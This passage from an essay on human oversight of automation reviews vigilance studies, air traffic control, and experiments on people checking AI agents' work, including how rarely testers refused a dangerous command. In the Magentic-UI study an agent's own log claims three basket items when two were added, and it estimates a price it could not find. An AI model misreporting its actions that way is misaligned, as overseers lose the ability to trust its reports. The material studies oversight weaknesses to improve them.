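A duty officer must also both notice when something on the screen is wrong and respond quickly when an alarm sounds. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a test that measures both abilities in one session. On a fifth of the trials, the middle arrow in a row appears well above or below the others, and the participant has to spot it. On another fifth, a countdown appears, and the participant presses any key to stop it as fast as possible. Caffeine and physical exercise have affected the two abilities differently. But the abilities overlap. In the experiment with the clock and the light, people detected double jumps best when they were also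 responding quickly to the flashes. Still, an officer who answers every alarm within seconds may be missing wrong refusals.

### Failing to see and declining to report

Vigilance researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people lose sensitivity during a watch or adopt a stricter criterion.

That year, as Klein and Feltmate recount, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that only the criterion became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor concluded that sensitivity fell. Broadbent and Gregory's result was awkward because their participants' detection rate had not fallen. They tried again in 1965 with flashes every 3.5 seconds, some slightly brighter than the rest, and again found no loss of sensitivity.

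Raja Parasuraman suggested in the 1970s that both sides could be right about different tasks. He had people listen for 45 minutes to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone in one of them. Others heard a series of tones and had to detect one that was slightly louder, which meant remembering how loud the normal tone was. In every condition, correct detections and false alarms both declined, as they would if people became more reluctant to respond. Sensitivity declined only for people who had to rely on memory at the faster rate.

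A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of conditions, including several with slow presentation. The average effect size was 0.71. Klein and Feltmate describe two reasons why researchers have since questioned such results. First, many studies recorded very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. Second, a person who looks away or daydreams for a minute makes no correct detections or false alarms during that time. In the data, this looks like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, although neither has changed.

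Newer methods can separate such lapses from the other two causes. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which all three contributed to the decline, and later studies in which only lapses and a stricter criterion reliably predicted it. The later findings are encouraging for an office, because a reviewer who can still recognise a wrong refusal as well as before may need a break, or better evidence that the flags are worth reading, more than training.

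Parasuraman's result is also relevant to the layout of the caseworker's screen. If the normal rent ceiling or last month's wages appear on a different page, she has to remember them, much as his listeners had to remember the loudness of a tone. But she reads a claim every few minutes, not every two seconds, so his experiment gives no reason to expect the same loss of sensitivity in her work. The result applies more closely to someone who watches decisions scroll past.

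### Rare targets and hasty key presses

Base rates affect reviewers as well as flagging rules. In an experiment from the late 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. The researchers varied how often this happened, from 2% to 36% of rows. Participants found a larger share of the targets when they were common, but also raised more false alarms. Over the session, participants grew more reluctant to report a target, and this shift was greater when targets were rare. Their ability to distinguish targets from other rows did not change with time.

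Some of this reluctance is reasonable, for the same reason that a caseworker should want stronger evidence before she overturns an unflagged decision. But when better software makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers see fewer of them and may let a larger share through. An upgrade could still reduce the total number of missed errors, but this possible drop in detection is a reason to measure the detection rate again afterwards.

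Some errors in keyboard experiments are not failures to notice, however. In a widely used test, digits appear one after another and people press a key for each of them except, say, the 3. After a long run of presses, they press for the 3 as well. "Oops!" is the paper that introduced this test. According to a recent analysis cited by Klein and Feltmate, these errors come from a readiness to press, and the digits are too easy to tell apart for the test to measure vigilance well. The military study that linked errors to mind-wandering used this test, so its result may reflect unchecked habits more than failures to see.

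People often know at once that they have made a slip. Somon and colleagues describe an early experiment by Rabbitt in which participants chose quickly among ten responses and could correct all their own errors without feedback.

A caseworker who has confirmed 40 refusals in a row is in a similar position to someone pressing a key for each digit. She may click "confirm" on the porter's claim and realise a second later that the wages were wrong. An undo button, or a short delay before the letter goes out, would let her correct that mistake, but wouldn't help if she never noticed it. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of error in an experiment that allows no corrections.

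### Checking an AI agent's work

Reviewing automated decisions differs from a clock test, in which the observer judges whether the hand has just jumped without being given a suggested answer. The reviewer sees a proposed answer, usually with reasons attached, and has to decide whether to believe it. The answer may be wrong even when every reason looks sound.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on this problem. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool in which an AI agent carries out tasks in a web browser. The tool lists the agent's plan and each action, adds summaries, and stores screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

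In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, asking the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

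In the aquarium task, noticing an error was not enough to correct it. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. In the pizza task, according to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two new items. This looks like automation complacency, with the added difficulty that the system under review produced the misleading record.

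Participants also complained that the record of the agent's actions was long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three summaries: a flowchart of the actions, a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, used each design to judge three finished tasks, two of which had wrong answers.

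Participants judged only 39% of the wrong outputs correctly with the flowchart, compared with 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task on average, against about six and a half for the others. Each design came with its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations support the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or that they would have done it in much the same way. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but hides the step at which the agent misread a page.

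The last study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers, under a soft limit of five minutes per task. They used a copy of the existing display for four tasks and a new display for the other four. The new display was built around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant action and screenshot. The tasks and displays were balanced across participants. The table shows the only division of the judgements that is consistent with the published averages for confidence and accuracy.

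| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct output | 5.05 | 4.71 |

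Participants caught just over half the errors with either display. The small gain in overall accuracy came from two correct outputs that participants had rejected with the old display, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not treat it as meaningful. Participants who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new display (effect size −0.65), but the confidence interval includes zero.

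Confidence rose most among people who had missed an error, with an effect size of 0.85. This needs replication, because there were only 11 such misses for each display and the interval barely excludes zero. If it holds, it matters for any office that asks reviewers to refer cases they are unsure about to a colleague. Reviewers using a better-looking screen could miss just as many errors but refer fewer of those cases.

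The green ticks in the new display may explain the misplaced confidence. The display put a tick next to each requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, so participants saw a tick even when the record was wrong. In the benefits office, the porter's claim would show a tick next to "earnings verified" because the software did find his wages in the payroll records. The tick would be accurate on that point but would still draw the caseworker's attention away from the date of the payment.

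Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic and whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could verify particular facts but could not tell whether the agent's search had been complete. The cleaner's case has the same difficulty. His file contains hours that belong to somebody else, but a reviewer could not spot this by comparing one page with another.

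These participants also had more time than the invented caseworkers in the benefits office example. They spent almost four minutes on each task with the existing display, could redo the work themselves in a browser, and knew they were there to judge whether the output was correct. They caught 54% of the errors, while the example assumed caseworkers would catch 70% in two and a half minutes. Checking a rent claim differs from checking a web search, and a trained caseworker may well do better, but the experiment doesn't support treating 70% as a cautious assumption.

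### Better than whom?

A person who misses half of an agent's errors may still improve on the agent working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) studied whether people and AI systems do better together in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The usual reading is that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. For example, if a person is right 70% of the time, the software 90% and the two together 85%, the combination does better than the person alone but worse than the software alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the meta-analysis as showing that the combination did worse on average than either alone, which is probably too strong.

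That comparison suits an employer deciding whether to keep a reviewer at all, but it is less suited to judging whether she does her job as a safeguard. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that oversight may achieve, each more demanding than the last: a person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it to outperform what either could do alone. A reviewer who adds a few harmless mistakes but stops the worst refusals could fall short of the third and still be worth having, though an average score that counts every mistake equally would not show it.

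Since the meta-analysis, researchers have studied agents that carry out tasks in many steps, and the results look somewhat better for collaboration. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several systems that performed better with human involvement than without it. In one benchmark with real users, however, communication errors occurred in 65% of cases. Another study found that involving people in an agent's planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. The improvement seems to come partly from people supplying information and preferences that the agent lacked, which is different from catching its mistakes. A supervisor has fewer chances to supply either when opening a claim that the software has already decided.

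### From one session to a year on shift

Some critics doubt that vigilance experiments reveal much about work. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the psychologist Hancock considers the vigilance decrement a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose a pointless watch on people who did not choose it and then record that they stop paying attention. In reply, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring in which detection also declined over time. But they also cite a study of mammogram reading in which it did not, and suggest that the stakes may explain the difference, since missing a double jump of a clock hand in an experiment harms nobody.

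Air traffic controllers watch screens on shifts that regularly exceed six hours, so their work is a good test of how far laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviews 34 studies that tried to measure or predict lapses in controllers' attention. Samples ranged from 2 to 57 people, and most had between 10 and 30. Twelve of the studies used students or trainees. Most of the 34 took place in simulators, and only four used data from real or realistic shifts.

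Many of these studies trained software to recognise a loss of vigilance or a high workload from brain activity, eye movements or heart rate, and reported accuracies between 64% and 100%. Most tested the software on the people whose data had trained it. In one of the few that tested it on new people, performance dropped markedly. No study validated a predictive model on live operations, so an office has no proven device for detecting which reviewer has stopped noticing errors.

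The benefits office also cannot tell from its logs whether a caseworker read the payslips, because each click on "confirm" is logged the same way whether they did or not. Aich and colleagues observe that a lapse of attention likewise leaves no trace in the records of a control room, which show what happened to the aircraft but not where the controller was looking.

A single session is good for comparing conditions. If a large enough experiment shows that the same people catch no more errors with a new display than with the old one, the office has learned something useful about the display before buying it. The result is much weaker evidence of how many errors a supervisor will catch in her eleventh month. Aich and colleagues note that most simulator studies tire people over one session, whereas fatigue at work builds up over a roster of several days and nights. At work, mistakes can also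 harm controllers' careers, and traffic is unscripted.

These differences could make real supervisors better or worse than laboratory volunteers at noticing errors. Accumulated fatigue should make them worse than volunteers who go home after an hour, but practice should help. Klein and Feltmate mention an early report that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next. Accountability could make a reviewer more careful, or more reluctant to contradict the software and take responsibility for the result.

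The difference in how often errors occur is the most awkward, because researchers have a practical reason for it. In the last of the agent studies, participants made 96 judgements, 48 of them on wrong outputs. At the benefits office's error rate of 1%, they would have had to judge 4,800 outputs to meet as many errors, which would have taken 320 hours at four minutes each. But the experiment with the disks suggests that people report targets more readily when they meet them often. A participant who finds something wrong with every second task is likely to approach the next one with more suspicion than a caseworker whose last 200 unflagged claims were all correct.

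## Simulator studies of stepping in only for exceptions

People who check an AI agent's finished work can take an extra minute without making the work worse. Air traffic controllers are less free to delay, because the aircraft keep moving while they think. They have to decide whether and when to step in, and researchers have studied both decisions in simulators.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception back more than a century. They quote the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 advised managers to have an assistant go through their reports and point out the unusually good and bad results. Taylor expected this to leave managers free to think about broader policy. However, his managers were reading summaries of work already done and did not have to take over a process while it ran.

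### Too little evidence or too little time

In the 1990s, aviation planners in the United States and Europe wanted to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when pilots could not resolve a conflict or the airspace became too busy. Dekker and Woods argue that this would put controllers in a double bind. Controllers who step in early have little evidence that anything is wrong and may restrict flights unnecessarily, but those who wait for better evidence have less time to act and take over a situation that is already getting worse.

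Suppose that one in 20 worrying situations seen ten minutes ahead turns into a real conflict, compared with one in two seen two minutes ahead. A controller who always acts at ten minutes intervenes needlessly 19 times for each useful intervention. One who waits until two minutes is right half the time but may be able to redirect only one aircraft. Better information at ten minutes would help, whereas changing when the controller acts only trades needless interventions for fewer options.

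Whoever sets the threshold for an automatic alarm still has to make the choice, only in advance. Dekker and Woods add that such an alarm gives the system only two modes, fully automatic before it sounds and fully manual afterwards. They prefer software that keeps reporting how hard it is working to hold things on target, so that the controller can look into a problem before taking over. They also recommend displays that show what could happen next.

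The dilemma is hard to resolve through experience. If a controller redirects an aircraft early and nothing happens, she cannot tell whether the intervention was necessary. After talking to practitioners, Dekker and Woods suggested that controllers might gradually intervene later, until a close call made them intervene early again.

They also distinguish an *anomaly*, something unusual in the process, from an *exception*, which they define as a judgement that whoever is in charge is not coping or soon will not be. A thunderstorm is an anomaly, but a controller needs to step in only if the pilots cannot find a safe way round it. By this definition, the benefits office's rules detect anomalies, such as the jump in the porter's earnings, but the jump is little indication of whether the software dealt with it properly.

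Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report of a similar problem in newly automated steelworks, where supervisors could not see clearly what the control system was doing. They often let faults grow because they did not know whether their own actions would interfere with the system's corrections.

### A silent aircraft

Dekker and Woods tested the idea before anyone built the new system by inventing incidents that could happen in it and asking working professionals to resolve them. In the incident they report most fully, four controllers (averaging almost 14 years' experience), a flight dispatcher and a pilot looked at a drawing of a future radar screen. Two streams of traffic crossed, and one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reports were also unreliable, and it had announced a climb just before the failure. It might have been heading for its home base or the nearest suitable airport.

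The group considered several ways of stepping in, from the most forceful to the mildest, and found an objection to each.

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | Controllers would suddenly have too much to do, and the spacing might be twice what was necessary |
| Ask all pilots to announce their manoeuvres in advance | The messages would swamp a controller who was dealing with an emergency |
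| Take control of only the leading aircraft | Nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do, and the mixture might bring aircraft together |
| Warn pilots about the silent aircraft | Nobody could tell them where it was going |

Eventually one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another pointed out that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays. The group never agreed on when to intervene, how many aircraft to include or how much authority to take from the pilots.

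When to intervene, how many aircraft to cover and how much control to take from them depend on one another. An early intervention has to cover many aircraft because it is not yet clear which ones the problem will affect. A late intervention has to take more control, and it can cover only a few aircraft because detailed instructions take time to give. Dekker and Woods found the same pattern when participants faced turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

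The exercise does not show how often real controllers would step in too late, because the display was static and six people discussed a single incident, which the researchers had designed to expose weaknesses. But the participants had no hard time limit, so time pressure cannot explain why they failed to agree. Dekker and Woods also claim that training and experience cannot remove the dilemma. This is logically plausible, but they did not test it, because their participants had only just learned the new rules.

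The objection to controlling only some of the aircraft is also relevant to *variable autonomy*, a popular proposal that lets a supervisor take control of some or all parts of a system and hand them back as circumstances change. Methnani and colleagues recommend it on principle and report no experiment. Judging by the controllers' discussion, taking over one part seems to work best when the other parts do not interact with it.

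### Approving plans that contain conflicts

The surveyed airline pilots preferred management by consent, which seems to avoid the dilemma because the automation acts only after a person agrees. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots notice what they are agreeing to.

Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. Either the instruction contained incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automated systems carried out a sound instruction inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed action go ahead.

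The pilots did particularly badly when the automated systems were at fault, and missed the most errors when those systems did more than the pilots expected. To notice an extra action, a pilot has to know beforehand which actions the instruction should produce. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and comments that they found the automation hard to predict and got poor feedback about what it was doing.

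*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automated systems both contributed to missed conflicts. Trusting the controller would plausibly make a pilot check less. The effect of distrusting the automation is more surprising, because one would expect distrust to make people more careful. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it least, but this is speculation.

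The 2001 experiment showed that experienced professionals can approve an action without noticing what is wrong with it. It tested only management by consent, so it leaves open whether pilots would have done better or worse under management by exception.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment on a simpler kind of approval, in which an aid called Caskade recommended manoeuvring left or right and participants could accept or reject its advice. They followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, this corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.5, compared with about 2.5 for the benefits office's flagging rules. People who saw a more transparent version of the aid followed its wrong advice slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

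### Consent and exception compared

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared the two arrangements directly. Participants supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers, and each photograph needed a label: friendly, enemy or neutral. Each person flew four missions with different amounts of help:

- With no assistance, they chose every label themselves.
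- In the advice condition, the drone suggested a label, but they still had to select one.
- Under consent, the drone selected the label and they confirmed or changed it.
- Under veto, which corresponds to management by exception, the drone applied the label and they could change it afterwards.

The 41 people in the analysis performed better under consent and veto than with advice or no assistance. They reported slightly more stress under veto than under consent. Designers therefore have a reason to let the software do the labelling, but only a weak reason to choose between consent and veto. Over half the participants had never operated a drone. Rebensky and colleagues also removed six people whose trust, or whose habit of taking photographs themselves, was far from the average. This may make the averages more stable, but it leaves out some people with unusually high or low trust, whom an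 employer would most want to know about.

Rebensky and colleagues also cite earlier drone research in which performance improved more when the software asked the operator for consent than under full manual control or full autonomy. They think this is because manual control gives the operator no relief, while full autonomy leaves her too uninvolved to step in well.

A larger experiment tested what happens when the automation misses something. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, trained 204 students to keep simulated aircraft apart. For half the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided whether each pair would come too close (a conflict). For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet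 higher, and it logged each change. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts without warning, and the students had to deal with those themselves.

Students whose software acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of these conflicts they resolved. Students whose software acted by itself also trusted it more, but their workload was only slightly lower, and that difference could have been due to chance. The group that had to judge the highlighted pairs was more involved but also raised more false alarms.

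Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a broader version of this pattern. As automation takes on more of a task, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Their own experiment supports only part of this, because it did not measure awareness. The software in the experiment also failed on a fifth of conflicts, so the students had far more reason to keep watching than caseworkers at the benefits office, where the error rate is 1%.

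### Watching traffic instead of directing it

Students may differ from professional air traffic controllers. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) had certified controllers handle simulated traffic under two conditions. In one, they found potential conflicts and resolved them by instructing pilots. In the other, they clicked a button when they saw a conflict and left the pilots to resolve it. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the following results.

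| | Directing traffic | Watching traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a conflict | 251 seconds | 197 seconds |
| Aircraft altitudes recalled | 16.7% | 6.3% |

The difference in recall was only marginally significant. In heavy traffic, with about 17 aircraft on the screen, controllers who were only watching took almost two minutes longer to detect a conflict, but they were no slower in moderate traffic, with about 11. Controllers missed 65% of potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, and the share they missed did not differ significantly between directing and watching.

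Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions either. Metzger and Parasuraman thought that directing traffic made monitoring easier but added the work of resolving conflicts. If so, having a supervisor only watch may save less effort than a manager expects. The controllers in the study were new to airspace without fixed routes, so practice might reduce the delay.

Both air traffic experiments suggest that heavy workload is a larger danger than the choice of arrangement. In the 2025 study, students became 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rating rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. Students gave these ratings before the failures, so a poor result cannot have caused a high workload rating. However, an earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, and several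 of its other findings did not recur. A manager would need better evidence before using such ratings to decide who should take a break.

### How many systems one person can run

Engineers call the number of systems that one person can run *fan-out*. The basic formula is

fan-out = (time a system can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1.

If a drone can fly alone for 18 minutes and each intervention takes 3, the fan-out, or the number of drones one supervisor can handle, is 18 / 3 + 1 = 7. After attending to one drone, the supervisor can spend three minutes on each of the six others before the first needs her again. This uses all her time, so if one intervention takes five minutes, the next drone has to wait.

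The formula also assumes that she notices at once which drone needs her and understands why. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to correct this. According to MIT lecture slides on the experiment, a drone may wait while the supervisor works out and carries out a solution, while she deals with other drones, or because she has been slow to respond to a new situation. If the supervisor in the example needs another three minutes before each intervention to work out what has happened, the fan-out falls to 18 / 6 + 1 = 4.

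In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the number of drones one person was predicted to control by up to 67%, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Management by exception should shorten the queue, but delays in situation awareness still reduced predicted capacity by 36%. For an operator who could otherwise control seven drones, a 67% reduction would leave about two and a 36% reduction between four and five.

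Automation that can run unattended for longer might therefore add less capacity than the basic formula implies. If the drones could fly alone for 57 minutes, the formula would allow 20. But the supervisor would return to each drone only once an hour and might remember little about it. If she needed three minutes to catch up each time, she could manage only ten.

Experiments have not produced a single limit on how many vehicles one operator can supervise. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, another version of the same paper, Cummings and Mitchell note that operators in earlier simulations had controlled one to 12 aircraft, depending on how autonomous the aircraft were. Rebensky and colleagues cite target-tracking studies in which a second vehicle improved performance but three or more were difficult to manage. They also cite a four-vehicle simulation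 in which workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered most when the operator had to communicate. A staffing rule borrowed from another task could easily be several times too high or too low. Fan-out also measures how many machines a person can keep running, which may be more than she can check for errors.

### Which results apply to an office

Benefit claims, unlike aircraft, are separate from one another. A caseworker who takes over the porter's claim does not make the next claim more dangerous, so the controllers' objection to partial control does not apply. Most of the dilemma also disappears when a decision can wait, because she can hold a refusal for a day on slight evidence, and this does little harm unless the rent is due.

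The clearest effect of passive monitoring in the simulator studies was a delay of between 12 seconds and two minutes. Such delays matter when aircraft are converging but hardly at all when a letter goes out the next morning. Neither air traffic experiment found that people in the more passive role missed a significantly larger share of problems, so an office can't cite them as proof that management by exception makes caseworkers miss more errors. But the experiments offer little reassurance either, because the students and controllers could see every aircraft on the screen, including those that the software had failed to deal with, while nobody in the office sees the cleaner's claim.

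The results on consent apply better to casework. If the software refuses the porter's claim and also cancels his local tax reduction, a caseworker who is checking whether the refusal is right may approve both, as the pilots approved automated actions that went further than they expected.

Fan-out fits a duty officer who watches several programs at once and has to understand each one again whenever she returns to it. It does not fit reading claims, because a caseworker usually finishes one claim before moving on to the next. For that work, comparing the total review time with the time available is more useful.

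She may also face the original dilemma when something goes wrong with many claims at once. The office settles about 417 claims an hour. If 6% of them are normally refused, she should expect 25 refusals an hour. One night a faulty payroll file raises the rate to 8%, and she sees 33. Chance alone would produce an hour with that many more than once a day, so she has little reason to stop the software. After four hours she has seen 133 refusals instead of 100, which would very rarely happen by chance, but by then the office has refused about 33 people because of the fault. If the letters go out only once a day, she can hold them while she investigates, whereas a controller cannot stop an aircraft in the air.

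## Workplace studies of the move from planning to exceptions

Bainbridge expected automation to leave people with monitoring and taking over, and a system that runs continuously gives them few natural occasions to plan. This suggests that exceptions will fill a supervisor's day. Testing this requires studies of people in their own jobs, because researchers decide what participants do in laboratory and simulator experiments. Most of the available workplace studies cover office staff and software developers, and few follow anyone for long.

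### Planners at 12 companies

Supply chain planners forecast how much customers will buy and arrange for factories and warehouses to have it ready. In *Augmentation or overwhelm?*, Shurrab and Jonsson (2026) compared job specifications for these planners between two groups of companies, twelve in all. Four companies (Amazon, Colgate-Palmolive, Tesla and the retailer The Warehouse Group) had adopted generative AI or were building it. The other eight had not.

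Shurrab and Jonsson used executives' statements, technical papers and analysts' reports to group the companies before they analysed the job specifications, so the wording of an advert could not affect a company's grouping. They also asked at least one planner at each of the eight non-adopters whether generative AI supported the work. They interviewed four managers, three of them at adopters, for 45 to 60 minutes each.

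The non-adopters mostly wanted planners who would follow the plan, keep accurate records and deal with deviations as they arose. A manager at GKN Automotive, a non-adopter, described the job as measuring outputs, finding deviations and correcting their causes. The adopters wanted people who could design the planning process and anticipate problems. The manager at Amazon said that planners might once have compared three scenarios for a big event, whereas AI could now generate three hundred, each with a probability. Planners there also made "million-dollar inventory decisions on their own", which had previously needed senior approval.

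Exception handling was more typical of the companies with older tools than of the adopters, the opposite of what we would expect if better automation simply replaced planning with exceptions. The non-adopters' planners already relied on software that processed orders, tracked stock and scheduled production, and they may have been handling exceptions because that software had taken over the routine work. If so, the move to exceptions happened with that earlier software, and generative AI has partly reversed it. Shurrab and Jonsson make a similar point when they write that earlier automation reduced planners' autonomy by standardising processes, but they have no data from before that software arrived, so this explanation remains a guess.

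Choosing among three hundred scenarios may not be much like planning, either. Amazon's manager said that an analysis that used to take six to eight hours now takes five minutes. A planner who spent one minute on each of the three hundred scenarios would need five hours, and would lose most of the time she had saved. Amazon's internal system avoids this by sending people only the scenarios that exceed a deviation threshold. Those scenarios are exceptions in the same sense as the porter's claim, so a planner whose job description says she designs systems may still spend much of her day working through a queue of exceptions.

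Job adverts can't establish how planners spend their time, because they describe the person an employer hopes to attract and lag behind practice. Amazon's planners, for example, query an internal AI tool in plain language, but the company's adverts don't mention it. Shurrab and Jonsson found that all 12 companies asked for advanced Excel in their adverts, while only one explicitly mentioned AI, machine learning or language models. Six companies' adverts included exception management, so at least two of the eight non-adopters didn't ask for it.

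The two groups also differ in ways that have little to do with generative AI. Few companies resemble Amazon in size or in how much of their own software they write. Tesla's specifications resembled those of the other adopters, even though the public evidence showed it hiring people to build generative AI, not using it in planning. Some companies may therefore have described their planners this way before the tools arrived. Shurrab and Jonsson reply that judging machine-made scenarios is a demand specific to generative AI, and that Amazon added AI literacy to its requirements after it introduced a new forecasting model in 2023. The timing at one company is weak evidence of causation. The comparison does show that employers can want something other than exception handling from people who work with highly automated systems.

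### Developers who supervise coding agents

Observation gives more direct evidence of how people work than job adverts do. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced software developers supervise AI agents that write code. Each developer worked on a task from a current project for up to about 40 minutes, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. Park and colleagues compared the diagrams with Sheridan's five tasks and identified seven stages of supervision. They then looked for the same stages in developers' discussions on Reddit, collecting 1,114 excerpts in a first pass through 30 threads.

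| Stage | What the developer does | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success | 204 |
| Monitor | Watches the agent as it works | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | 74 |
| Review | Checks the finished work | 366 |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | 127 |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | 40 |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that guide later tasks | 230 |

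The developers here still planned, rather than only handling exceptions. They wrote down what they wanted in some detail, and because the agents could act on plain language, the plan also served as the instructions. Some revised the plan several times and asked a second AI system to criticise it. On Reddit, developers said they planned more so that they could supervise less afterwards. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could touch and the things it must not do. Another claimed that a well-structured plan let agents run for days without interruption, but Park and colleagues could not check this.

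Developers often did not watch the agent continuously. Several left it running while they planned another task, and one reported sometimes just watching YouTube. They then reviewed the finished work, which Sheridan had treated as part of monitoring. Review accounts for a third of the excerpts, planning for 18% and monitoring for 7%. These shares reflect what people write about and may not match how they spend their time, especially since Park and colleagues chose threads rich in such excerpts.

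Developers have an obvious time to plan because each task has a start and an end, whereas the benefits software runs continuously. Their experience is therefore weak evidence that planning would continue in casework.

Some developers also built their own exception systems. One set up a relay that passed messages between two agents and froze and alerted the developer whenever anything unusual happened. Others had agents check one another's code for obvious mistakes first, so that the human reviewer could concentrate on the rest. These exceptions depended on planning, since the developer had to decide beforehand what would count as unusual. Someone in the benefits office did the same when writing the rule about jumps in earnings, but the caseworkers who clear the flags may never have met that person.

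Park and colleagues saw only a small part of each developer's work, whereas Anthropic puts average use of its coding agent, Claude Code, at 20 hours a week per user. The participants also saw Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, which may have steered them towards it. Most of the Reddit threads came from forums about coding agents, where enthusiasts are likely to be over-represented.

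Park and colleagues did not measure whether more planning led to fewer errors, and it may not always do so. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who have worked hard on a plan may be especially tempted to make these assumptions. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing that current agents undermine the people who oversee them, so they give less space to opposing evidence.

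### What people approve and when they interrupt

Usage records cover far more people than an observational study can, but they show only clicks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

The gap between the figures for commands and plans suggests that people save their attention for decisions that seem to matter. Similarly, in a Microsoft Research survey, people who saw a task as low-stakes tended to review AI output less critically. The 97% could still be consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. The 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans people caught, because someone may reject a sound plan simply to get a different one.

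Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to find out how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers worked on coding tasks in a separate environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission prompts. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

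In the web-agent experiment described earlier, people who knew they were there to judge the output caught 54% of the errors. Anthropic's testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for, and they had a coding task to finish. Their situation was closer to that of a caseworker who wants to clear the queue. The tasks in the two studies also differed in other ways, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure the effect of knowing what to look for.

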